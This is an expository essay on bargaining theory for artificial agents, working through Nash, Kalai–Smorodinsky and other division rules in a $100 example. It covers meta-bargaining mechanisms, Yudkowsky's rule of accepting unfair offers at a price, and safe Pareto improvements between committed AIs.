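Nash's demand game has too many equilibria, and in 1953 he proposed to escape "this troublesome non-uniqueness" by making the players slightly unsure which claims are compatible. Claims that total $100.01 then very probably succeed, and the chance of success falls quickly but continuously as the excess grows. Nash then asked which equilibrium remains as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

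Suppose A and B are at the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and each considers asking for another dollar. The dollar would raise A's utility by about 1.6% or B's by about 1.3%, and asking for it would add the same risk of failure in either case. A therefore has more reason to ask. Their incentives are equal only where an extra dollar raises both utilities by the same percentage. If B receives y dollars, an extra dollar raises A's utility by a fraction 1/(100 − y) and B's by 1/(2y), so this happens when 100 − y = 2y, which is also the equation for the Nash split.

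The argument assumes that both sides see the same risk in an extra dollar. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) drops this assumption and lets overshooting reduce the two players' expected payoffs at different rates. The surviving equilibrium then maximises a weighted Nash product, and with suitable weights, any split that gives both players something can survive. For A and B, the Kalai–Smorodinsky split survives if A thinks an extra dollar is about 24% riskier than B thinks it is. Duman and Trockel conclude that the ordinary Nash split is no more stable than the weighted ones, and that its symmetry is an assumption of the argument.

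Nash's use of one probability for both players is reasonable if the doubt is about how much money there is, because a pair of claims then succeeds or fails for both at once. But this assumes that the players have the same beliefs, and separately trained agents may not. The form of the uncertainty also matters. *Nash’s demand game and resource-allocation* finds that when the players divide a single resource, some kinds of uncertainty leave only the Nash split, while others leave every efficient split in which both get something.

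Luce and Raiffa objected more bluntly. They accepted the mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted in Duman and Trockel). If A and B both know there is exactly $100, they have no uncertainty to reason from, and an agent can ignore the smoothed game without being wrong about the real one.

Other changes to the game also leave a single answer. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the players take turns making offers, and the money loses a little value to them with each round of delay. If both value dollars alike and each round reduces the value by 10%, the first proposer keeps about 52.6% of the money and the other player accepts at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the first proposer's advantage disappears as the players become more patient, and the result approaches the Nash split. If one player is more impatient, that player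 gets less, whether or not anyone thinks patience should be rewarded.

In *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, Anbarci and Boyd obtained a different division by changing what happens when the players' demands are incompatible. With some probability the game continues, and a random draw decides whose demand to carry out. The most robust equilibrium of this game gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. The example of A and B suggests why. If the game continues three times in four, B would demand the whole $100 rather than accept the Nash split, since that would earn it 29.58 on average instead of 28.87. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, neither player gains by demanding everything.

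Rasmusen's own model also has a unique equilibrium. Each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness brings a larger share but a greater risk of breakdown. The player with the larger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough, which leads two identical players to an even split. But a unique equilibrium does not by itself prevent breakdown. In his first example the talks fail half the time, though in other versions of the model that risk can be as small as one likes.

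### When the two sides use different criteria

Suppose A reasons by risk dominance and claims $66.67, while B treats an even split of the money as focal and claims $50. The claims total $116.67, which exceeds the $100 available, so both agents get nothing. Their disagreement about fairness has become a disagreement about how to select an equilibrium. Each agent also has a self-interested reason to favor its own criterion, since A gains from risk dominance and B from the even split.

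Harsanyi and Selten, who founded the theory, originally recommended hunting the stag because they gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Harsanyi reversed that judgement in 1995. An agent designed from the earlier version of the theory could therefore fail to coordinate with one designed from the later version, even in a game where their interests coincide completely.

Nash's axioms, risk dominance, Nash's smoothing argument and Rubinstein's alternating offers all support the Nash split. Agents looking for common ground might reasonably notice this, which gives the Nash rule some claim to being focal. The claim is limited, because all four arguments treat the parties symmetrically and Anbarci and Boyd's game leads to a different split. It also doesn't give B a reason to accept $33.33 when B expects A to settle for $61.80. B would have to believe that A will follow the Nash rule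 too, so the agents need either a common convention or some procedure for choosing the rule.

Researchers who build artificial agents often assume that this requirement is met. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) gives an algorithm for two agents that play the same game repeatedly without knowing its payoffs in advance. When both agents run the algorithm (self-play), their average shortfall per round from the egalitarian result shrinks towards zero as they play more rounds. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm could reach the egalitarian result against a wider class of opponents.

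*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) applies all four division rules to route planning. Two agents travel to separate destinations and can save time by meeting at certain points, for instance to open a gate together. They may prefer different meeting points, as in Bach or Stravinsky. An algorithm lists each equilibrium for which no other is better for both agents. Each division rule then selects a lottery over the list, and the agents use a shared signal to determine which plan to follow. Because both agents' gains are measured in time saved, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which compare gains between agents, don't need an invented exchange rate.

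Shedlezki and Agmon tested the four rules on thousands of randomly generated journeys. In cases with more than one equilibrium, the rules produced nearly identical individual travel times. The utilitarian rule gave the lowest total times and the egalitarian rule the highest. They conclude that agents can adopt a shared social objective without giving up much individually.

If that holds for a given journey, an agent loses little by accepting the other's rule. But the results are averages over random journeys in which neither agent had a built-in advantage, so an agent's gains on some journeys could cancel its losses on others. Both agents in the experiments also followed the same rule and the same signal. Without that agreement, each agent could go to the meeting point its own rule picked and find no partner there.

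## Bargaining over which rule to use

A and B get nothing when A follows the Nash rule and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, so they might do better by agreeing on a rule before either claims any money. Economists call this meta-bargaining. Van Damme (1986) introduced the idea in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* by modeling the choice of a rule as a game.

### Van Damme's procedure

Each side names a division rule and then has to stick to it. The rest is mechanical:

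1. Apply both rules to the set of possible agreements. A's claim is what A's rule gives A, and B's claim is what B's rule gives B.
2. If the two rules pick the same agreement, stop there.
3. If they conflict, remove every agreement that would give either side more than it claimed.
4. Apply the same two rules to the agreements that remain, and repeat.

Kıbrıs points out that each side still demands a payoff, as in Nash's demand game, but must now justify the demand with an acceptable rule.

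In the first round of the $100 example, A claims $66.67 and B claims $38.20. Together, these exceed the $100 by $4.87. The procedure removes every agreement that gives A more than $66.67 or B more than $38.20. The Nash split is still available, so by contraction independence the Nash rule picks it again, and A's claim stays at $66.67.

B's claim changes. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for, and the cut has lowered those maximums from 100 to 66.67 for A and from 50 to 30.90 for B. If B receives y dollars, the new Kalai–Smorodinsky split solves:

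(100 − y) / 66.67 = 5√y / 30.90

The solution is y ≈ 35.62, which gives each side about 96.6% of its new maximum. B therefore claims $35.62 in the second round, and the two claims now exceed $100 by $2.29.

B's claim then drops to $34.44, $33.88 and so on. Whenever the claims add up to more than $100, Kalai–Smorodinsky requires both sides to give up the same percentage of utility. B does so each time, but A returns to $66.67, so the total is still above $100 and B has to concede again. B's claim can settle only at $33.33, where A's can be met in full. The excess roughly halves with each round because, near the Nash split, a dollar is worth about the same percentage of utility to both sides. Equal percentage concessions would therefore take about half the excess from each side, but only B gives up its half. By the tenth round the claims exceed $100 by less than a cent.

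### What the theorem proves

Van Damme let the players name only admissible rules, which must satisfy Pareto-optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity means that a party does not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules meet all four conditions. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules are not scale invariant, so neither A nor B can name its favourite. For any sum between $33.33 and $38.20, some admissible rule would give B that sum.

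*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that the Nash rule is the only admissible rule that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. If both sides name the Nash rule, neither can gain by naming another admissible rule instead.

Kıbrıs makes the stronger claim that the game's only equilibrium is for both sides to name the Nash rule. That can't be true for every individual problem. If A and B each valued every dollar equally, symmetry and Pareto-optimality would make every admissible rule split the money equally, so any pair of rules would be an equilibrium.

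The $100 example shows why the Nash rule has an advantage. Suppose the players can name only the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Whatever B does, A gets $66.67 by naming Nash and $61.80 by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky. So A names Nash, and B gets $33.33 whichever rule it names. B would get $38.20 only if both players named Kalai–Smorodinsky.

The procedure leaves $4.87 unallocated in one combination, when A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed in *A note on van Damme's mechanism* that the mechanism can produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal, and proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusions.

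A more serious limit is that the procedure depends on restricting the agents to admissible rules. Suppose B could name the egalitarian rule and claim $60.96. The egalitarian split remains available after every cut, and the egalitarian rule, like the Nash rule, satisfies contraction independence, so B would never lower its claim. A would keep claiming $66.67, and the gap between their claims would never shrink.

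Weighted Nash rules cause the same problem. They give one side's gain more weight in the product to reflect greater bargaining power, and Kıbrıs notes that they satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. If B's gain has twice the weight of A's, the rule gives B $50, and B's claim stays at $50 throughout van Damme's procedure. The procedure can settle a dispute when only one side's claim stays fixed, but it deadlocks when both do. A and B must therefore already agree on which rules are admissible, and exclude the ones they have most reason to dispute.

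*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a different game that drops the restriction. Any number of players can take part and name any rule, and the game still supports the Nash rule. This answers the complaint about excluded rules, but the players still have to agree to play the game.

### Other mechanisms, other winners

In this literature, a mechanism is a function that takes a bargaining problem and the two rules the players have named, and returns an outcome. The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism, and a different rule won. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2002), Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only rule that passes van Damme's equilibrium test under Chun's version. Chun's mechanism can return outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal. The 2002 paper fixes some of the mechanism's faults, and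 Kalai–Smorodinsky still wins.

Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, further modified Chun's mechanism so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium choice in every problem.

Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, reached a different result with a mechanism based on step-by-step bargaining. Each side's dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other does, is to name the dictatorial rule that gives itself all the gains. These two demands lead to an agreement known as the discrete Raiffa solution, whereas in the demand game they would lead to no agreement.

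That solution starts from a fair coin toss between the best outcome for A and the best for B. The toss gives A an average utility of 50 and B an average of 25, and these become the new disagreement point. B would be just as happy with a certain $25, so the agents can still improve on the toss. The next toss is between $75 for A and $50 for B, the most each could get without leaving the other below the new disagreement point. It raises A's average utility to 62.5 and B's to 30.18. Further steps converge on a split that gives B about $36.96.

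| Mechanism | Rule it supports | B's share of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme, Trockel | Nash | $33.33 |
| Naeve-Steinweg, averaging | Discrete Raiffa | $36.96 |
| Chun | Kalai–Smorodinsky | $38.20 |
| Naeve-Steinweg, variant of Chun's | Egalitarian | $60.96 |

Two other mechanisms look more like mediation. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes one that improves the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. One way to do this is to guarantee each side the smaller of the two amounts that the rules would give it. A would then be sure of $61.80 and B of $33.33, leaving $4.87 to divide. The two rules hardly differ over so small a sum, and both bring B's total to about $35.74. The outcome of such a procedure falls between those of the rules the players named, and the procedure does not favour one rule in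 general.

Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza propose a mechanism called Unanimous-Concession in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (2012; journal version 2020). They show that it produces the Nash split when the two agents hold "dual egalitarian criteria", which are mirror-image versions of equal treatment. The Nash split is then a compromise between two other ideas of fairness, so an agent might accept it without thinking that the product of gains matters in itself.

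Different rules win under different mechanisms because each mechanism rewards different behaviour. Van Damme's mechanism cuts options, which favours a rule that ignores the lost ones. Averaging favours an extreme opening demand. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) found that a single feature of a mechanism can determine which rule wins. In their mechanism, players either revise their claims to seek a compromise or press them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result is the Nash split if players can never revise their claims, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split if they always can.

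A designer can make nearly any rule win by choosing the game. Kıbrıs mentions a class of games that Miyagawa devised in 2002. For every rule that maximises a suitably well-behaved welfare function, the class contains a game whose equilibrium is the agreement that the rule picks. The existence of a mechanism that supports the Nash rule is therefore weak evidence that the Nash rule is the right one.

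### The regress

Suppose A proposes van Damme's mechanism and B proposes Chun's. Both can work out where each mechanism leads, so A still expects $66.67 and B still expects $38.20. Together they expect $4.87 more than the sum available, as they did when arguing about rules. They could look for a procedure to choose between the mechanisms, but each procedure would also lead to a split that one of them prefers.

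Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down" and uses it to argue against the hope that developers can leave bargaining problems for more capable AI systems to solve. Greater intelligence would help A and B calculate the consequences of each mechanism, but those calculations turn the choice of a mechanism into a dispute about money.

The regress shows that no mechanism can justify its own use. A and B could still agree on one, because both would do better under any mechanism in the table than with no deal, but they need some reason to choose the same one.

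### Where the regress might stop

Torges raises the possibility that reasonable agents could work out together which axioms a division rule should satisfy, but warns that training may not select for that kind of reasoning. Argument can narrow the choice of rules. If A and B both accept scale invariance, for example, they must reject the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which removes the largest clash.

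But respectable axioms also support different rules. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) starts from the standard axioms of individual choice under risk and finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies them. The axioms imply that randomising can make a party neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off. Together with some other standard axioms, these two consequences lead to the relative utilitarian rule, which rescales each side's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises the sum. In the $100 example this rule gives B only $25, so A has a good reason to find Peitler's axioms persuasive and B has one to dispute them.

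Kıbrıs observes that an axiom need not be desirable in every application, so two agents could also agree on the mathematics but disagree about what sort of negotiation they are in. He adds that the theory treats two negotiations as identical if they have the same possible utilities and the same disagreement point, an assumption some critics reject. A party who thinks that need or past contribution should count for its own sake can't express this by naming any of the rules above. Reducing the number of candidate rules is also not enough in the demand game, because the deal fails whether the combined demands exceed the amount available by $4.87 or by $54.71.

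Not knowing which rule favours them may help agents agree more than argument does. Consider an agent that bargains for many clients, half of them in A's position and half in B's. If its counterparts use the same rule, it wins $50 per deal on average under either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. It wants everyone to use the same rule but doesn't care which, so a suggestion could be enough to settle the choice. Partial ignorance also helps. If 60% of its clients are in A's position, it averages $53.33 under Nash and $52.36 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, a difference of 97 cents per deal, compared with $4.87 if all its clients were in A's position. Torges makes a similar argument about developers, who can't yet tell which arrangement would favour their own systems.

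This remedy has to come before the parties know which of them gains from which rule, and A and B already know. A party that later finds that the rule works against it may also want to reopen the choice. In a single deal, it gains nothing by deviating from a rule that the other side will follow. In repeated dealings, it may gain by forgoing a few agreements to move the other side to a better one, as Torges notes of coordination games generally.

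A and B might instead share a higher-order norm, a norm for handling disagreements about norms. An obvious candidate is to split the difference between what the two rules give B, which comes to $35.76. Different compromises can produce nearly the same division. The version of Anbarci and Yi's procedure worked out above differs from this one by two cents, so even agents with different higher-order norms might have little left to argue about.

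A norm of compromise rewards exaggeration. If B expects A to split the difference, B should name the egalitarian rule, which moves the midpoint to $47.15. A should then reply with the utilitarian rule, which brings the midpoint back to $33.61. In Naeve-Steinweg's averaging mechanism, exaggeration reaches its limit and each side demands everything. The agents still reach a deal, but the rules they name no longer show what they think is fair. Splitting the difference therefore suits agents that sincerely follow their rules better than agents that choose them strategically.

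Custom can stop the regress without anyone justifying the stopping point. If everyone in a market already uses one rule, a newcomer does best to use it too. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asked which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm when its members can impose other outcomes at a cost. The answer may be the Nash split, the Kalai–Smorodinsky split or an equal division of the money, depending on the assumptions about technology. Separate societies could therefore have different stable customs, and their members could clash when they meet. Torges describes how a custom might form between two AI labs whose early systems deal badly with each other. Each lab adjusts its own system until the problems stop. He expects the chances of this working to depend on how fast and continuously AI develops, because trial and error requires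 failures small enough to learn from.

The most dependable way to end the regress is for an outside party with authority over both sides to choose the mechanism. The operator of a marketplace, for example, could require every agent trading there to use van Damme's. A and B would then have no mechanism to argue about, and they could use the theorem to decide what to name. But if the two sides have to agree on the outside party first, the regress returns, because B will look for an arbitrator who favours Chun's mechanism.

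Even when the rule is imposed, an agent may gain by misrepresenting its utilities if the other can't verify them. Kıbrıs explains that under the Nash rule, a party does best to appear as little averse to risk as it can. When a single good is at stake, the result is an equal split. If B can pass as valuing every dollar equally, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give it $50. A and B then have no reason to dispute which of the two rules to use, but A gets $16.67 less than it would under the Nash rule if B were honest.

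## Accepting unfair offers at a price

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent may accept a deal it considers unfair to itself, provided the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. This policy falls between splitting the difference, which rewards exaggeration, and refusing every unfair offer, which gives up deals that would help both sides.

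### Yudkowsky's rule

The example is four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In each round, mutual cooperation gives both players 3 and mutual defection gives both 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Over four rounds, mutual cooperation gives (12, 12), with A's payoff first, and mutual defection gives (8, 8). The players can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements.

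B might offer to cooperate in three rounds if A cooperates in all four, for payoffs of (9, 14). A would get 1 more than from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks A should still refuse, so as not to invite exploitation.

Now suppose the disagreement is smaller and sincere. A thinks (12, 12) is fair, and B thinks (11, 13) is. If A accepts (11, 13), B gains a point from holding a view that favours B, and other agents have a reason to adopt similar views. If neither gives way, both get 8. Under the rule, A can accept (10, 11), which gives A 2 more than no deal and gives B less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with A. B can accept for the same reason, since A gets less than the 11 that B thought fair.

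To find such a deal, each agent prepares a descending list that starts with the division it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for the agent and slightly worse for the other side, as in (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Two such lists should meet unless one agent's idea of fairness is badly skewed. An agent can also end its list early and settle for no deal.

The penalty has to account for the other side's alternatives. Suppose a buyer insists on an unfairly low price for paperclips, and the seller responds by selling only half as many at that price. If the buyer can get the other half from another seller on the same terms, it gets everything it wanted and suffers no penalty.

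### Refusing with a set probability

In the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or refuse, but it can create intermediate outcomes on average by randomising. Suppose the sum is $10, the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers $4. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have earned slightly more by offering $5.

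| Offer | Proposer keeps | Acceptance probability | Responder's average | Average loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 83.3% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 71.4% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | $8 | just under 62.5% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 55.6% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A responder that refused everything below $5 would also make low offers unprofitable, but it would earn nothing from them.

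A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's proposal came close to this version. In the prisoner's dilemma example, A would accept (11, 13) 80% of the time and otherwise defect throughout. B then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and A averages 10.4. At exactly 80%, B neither gains nor loses by insisting on its own view, so A needs to go slightly lower to give B a reason to concede. The general limit on the probability is:

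(other side's fair payoff − its no-deal payoff) / (payoff it demands − its no-deal payoff)

The policy still wastes money when both sides are sincere. A proposer who believes it deserves $6 will offer $4, and the pair will lose $1.67 on average over a disagreement about $1. In the $100 example, suppose A proposes the Nash split and keeps $66.67, while B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and thinks A should have $61.80. B accepts with a probability just under 92.7%, so the average loss is about $7.30. This is more than the $4.87 in dispute because each refusal destroys the whole $100, but the pair still does much better than if B always refused. If A is utilitarian and B is egalitarian, B accepts A's offer of $6.25 only about 41.6% of the time, and the average loss rises to $58.36, more than half of the $100.

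When breakdown is very harmful, a small risk of it is enough to remove the gain from an unfair demand. Suppose two drivers play chicken, and each loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If they toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2. Against a driver who insists on going straight, swerving just under 97.1% of the time keeps that driver's average below 2, but about one game in 35 ends in a crash.

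To calculate the right odds of accepting, an agent must know how much utility the other side stands to gain. If B asks for $38.20 and A thinks $33.33 is fair, the ratio is 87.3% in dollars but 93.4% in B's utility. A would refuse too often if it used the dollar ratio. If A knew nothing about B's utility, it could not safely accept any unfair demand, because it could not tell which odds would let B gain by making one.

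### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested that each side should receive what the other considers fair for it. In the prisoner's dilemma example, B thinks A should get 11 and A thinks B should get 12, so the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In the $100 example, A would get $61.80 and B $33.33, leaving only the disputed $4.87 unspent. When B randomises, the average loss is $7.30.

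An agent can't raise its own payoff under this rule by skewing its idea of fairness, because that idea affects only what the other side gets. The agents might want to share the leftover $4.87, but splitting it equally would reward exaggeration again, since B would gain 50 cents for every dollar it took off its figure for A's fair share. Another reader of Yudkowsky's proposal suggested giving the leftover to a third party, which works only if the third party can't be bribed to return some of it.

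The main objection to Armstrong's rule is that each side can harm the other without losing anything itself. If B declares that A's fair payoff is 8, A drops from 11 to 8 while B still gets 12. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that pick whichever outcome is worse for the other side when their own payoffs are equal. Even an agent that isn't a pirate could harm the other side through a small error or slight spite, since its own payoff wouldn't change. B could also threaten to declare a lower fair payoff for A unless A made concessions. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B would lose something each time it lowered A's payoff, and even a tiny loss would be enough to stop a pirate.

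Armstrong's rule is the special case of Yudkowsky's in which the penalty is zero. A heavier penalty gives the other side more reason to accept an agent's idea of fairness, but it also wastes more when two sincere agents disagree. Agents that trust each other's sincerity would therefore want the penalty close to zero.

That becomes risky if some agents accept anything. Yudkowsky pointed out that when agents lose nothing by skewing against most others, a single exploitable agent gives everyone a reason to skew. The skewed agents then lose a great deal when they meet each other. The acceptance odds in the $10 game have the same weakness. If one responder in ten accepts every offer and the rest follow the table, a proposer who demands $9 averages about $5.40. To make that demand unprofitable, the rest would have to accept $1 no more than 50.6% of the time, instead of 55.6%.

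### Intersecting sets of acceptable outcomes

Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a construction for any number of players. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The players keep only the outcomes that appear in every set, then choose one that is Pareto-optimal among those. If several qualify, the choice is arbitrary.

Arbitrary sets of outcomes might not share an outcome. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the others do, each player has at least one response it regards as avoiding exploitation. These responses must also satisfy a form of continuity, so that a small change in the others' behaviour doesn't force an unrelated response. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the sets share an outcome.

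In one example, two players each choose a probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. A player's utility is twice the other's probability minus its own, so full cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Both players mildly favour themselves. Each thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2 × 1 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the other 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

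Each player is willing to accept less than 1.1, but for every unit it falls short, it lowers the other's limit by 0.1. If their utilities are u and v, the two conditions are:

v ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u)

u ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − v)

At the best outcome that meets both conditions, u and v are equal and both limits bind. This gives 0.9u = 0.69, so each player gets about 0.77. Each asked for 10% more than it would get from full cooperation and ended up with 23% less. Both would prefer full cooperation, but each rejects it because the other would get 1, which is above the limit of 0.79.

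Most of the loss comes from the disagreement itself, since Armstrong's rule would give each player 0.8 even without a penalty. The loss grows quickly as the players' views diverge. If each player thought it needed to cooperate only 75% of the time and applied the same penalty, each would get about 0.42.

The construction can also fail to settle on one division. Suppose A objects only when B gets more than A does, while B always cooperates and considers any resulting outcome fair. Every level of cooperation by A is then acceptable to both and Pareto-optimal, so fairness gives no basis for choosing among them.

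### The ROSE value

The ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), which dates from 2022, uses mutual refusal as a starting point for further bargaining. Each side works out how much it could extract if it moved first and the other only responded, and it limits the other to what remains. Applying both limits produces a wasteful outcome, as in Armstrong's rule, and the parties then share the gain from improving on it. Neither side can enlarge its share by exaggerating further, because the limits already reflect the most that each could extract.

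Applying this to the $100 example requires an exchange rate between the two utilities, which comes from the agreement itself. The ROSE value gives B $44.44, for utilities of 55.56 for A and 33.33 for B. At that split, moving one more dollar to B would lower A's utility by 1 and raise B's by 0.375, so the method treats those amounts as equal. If the agents could trade utility at that rate, A would get 100 by moving first and leave B with 16.67, while B would get 50 by moving first and leave A with 11.11. Starting from what each gets when the other moves first, equal gains at that rate are 44.44 for A and 16.67 for B, which brings them back to the ROSE split.

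The ROSE value mainly adds resistance to threats. Suppose A acquires a way to reduce B's utility by 10 units if the talks fail. The Nash rule, which measures gains from the disagreement point, would then cut B's share from $33.33 to $26.47. The threat doesn't change the most that either side could demand, so the ROSE value still gives B $44.44 and A has no reason to acquire the threat.

Some threats still work. If A can spoil only the options that B prefers, A may get more. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE points, and the parties may disagree about which to use. For A and B, $44.44 is another defensible figure, alongside $33.33 and $38.20.

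### Will capable agents agree on what is fair?

Yudkowsky assumed that each agent had some definition of a fair outcome, and he did not try to supply one himself. But he argued that penalties would give everyone a reason to respect "the Galactic Schelling Point", a division that even very different minds might converge on. One reader suggested the Nash rule as this division.

Supporters of this approach expect refusals to be rare between capable agents, because a proposer who knows the responder's policy can't gain from an unfair offer. Committing to such an offer in advance doesn't help the proposer either, because the responder treats an offer of $4 the same way whether or not the proposer can still change it.

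DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), grants that the descending lists avoid conflict without rewarding skewed demands if both agents agree to use them. But an agent may have committed to a demand before it learned the other's policy. Suppose a proposer in the $10 game must fix its demand in advance and thinks there is a 20% chance that the responder accepts any offer. If it expects the responder to follow the odds in the table otherwise, a demand for $9 looks worth about 0.2 × $9 + 0.8 × $5 = $5.80, which beats a safe $5. The proposer will make the demand even if no responder actually accepts every offer. If it expected flat refusal instead of the table's odds, the demand would look worth only $1.80. Milder refusals save more deals, but they also reduce the proposer's loss when it guesses wrong.

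An agent might also decline to use the lists. If B expects A to back down in an ordinary dispute, B may worry that joining the procedure will make A bolder, since A would no longer fear an all-out conflict. A could promise not to raise its demands, but DiGiovanni notes that to make the promise credible, A would have to show what it would have demanded if B had stayed out.

B could avoid a wrong guess by waiting to see A's policy. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why it might not, even if both agents can make fully credible commitments and have no other secrets. A's program may demand more from anyone who looked at it first, because an agent that looks is probably willing to adapt. A may also demand more if B promises to lower its demand whenever the two conflict. B may therefore prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of breakdown. A related model, *A high-level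 model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), lets agents close their information channels to show that the other side can't influence them. If both do so, they may lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of a resource.

If A and B knew that they made decisions in the same way, each could in principle infer the other's choice from its own, without communicating. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model a problem differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories may have learned different lessons. Past behaviour is only a partial guide to what an agent will choose, because its earlier dealings may have involved much lower stakes. DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may fall into clusters whose members predict one another well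 but predict outsiders poorly.

Greater intelligence doesn't clearly solve the problem, since it helps agents exploit each other as well as cooperate. An agent can have an incentive to ignore the other side's demand. A common reply is that a rational agent never needs to avoid information, because it can decide in advance how to respond to whatever it learns. Deciding in advance keeps the agent from being harmed by what it learns, but doesn't remove the incentive to ignore the demand. DiGiovanni argues that if both agents ignore each other's demands, they are in effect choosing simultaneously, and different starting beliefs can still lead them to clash.

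DiGiovanni does not think such clashes are inevitable, and expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more counterparts will accept them. The dispute is therefore over how often agents will guess wrong, which neither side's argument can establish. But the argument that the policy is not enough to prevent clashes is sound, because a policy can't deter a counterpart that committed before learning of it.

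Accepting some unfair offers still limits the damage from a wrong guess. If the proposer has irrevocably demanded $6 of the $10, a responder following the table accepts about five times in six. This works only if one side is still free to respond. If one side has locked in a demand for $6 and the other a demand for $5, neither can accept the other's offer, and they need some way to revise the outcome afterwards, such as renegotiation.

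## Improvements that need no shared idea of fairness

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%.

Each AI could promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible commitment, but others can exploit an agent that is known to back down.

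A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Two AIs that each demand 60% could keep those demands and change what happens when they clash. Suppose a war would destroy half the resource and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so each would get 25% on average. The AIs could agree to simulate the war instead and give the simulated winner everything. Each would then get 50% on average without having to accept the other's view of a fair division. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

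### A demand game with numbers

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the concept with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both countries are armed, their payoffs are as follows, with the first country's payoff listed first:

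| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same except when both countries make demands. Then there is no war, and each gets 1 instead of −3. But neither will disarm alone, since an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5.

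The parliaments can improve the result without knowing what their commissions will decide. They tell both commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same demands as before. The result changes only if they would have gone to war, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones, because otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

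The commissions have to treat a harmless clash as if it were a disaster. If they valued it at its true worth of 1, each would always do better by demanding the desert, getting 1 instead of 0 if the other demanded it and 2 instead of 1 if the other refrained. Both would then demand it and get 1. The change would no longer be safe, because a country that would otherwise have taken the desert unopposed would lose a point.

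In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. They go to war one time in sixteen, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise this average to 1. The parliaments don't need to predict any of this, but they do need to assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

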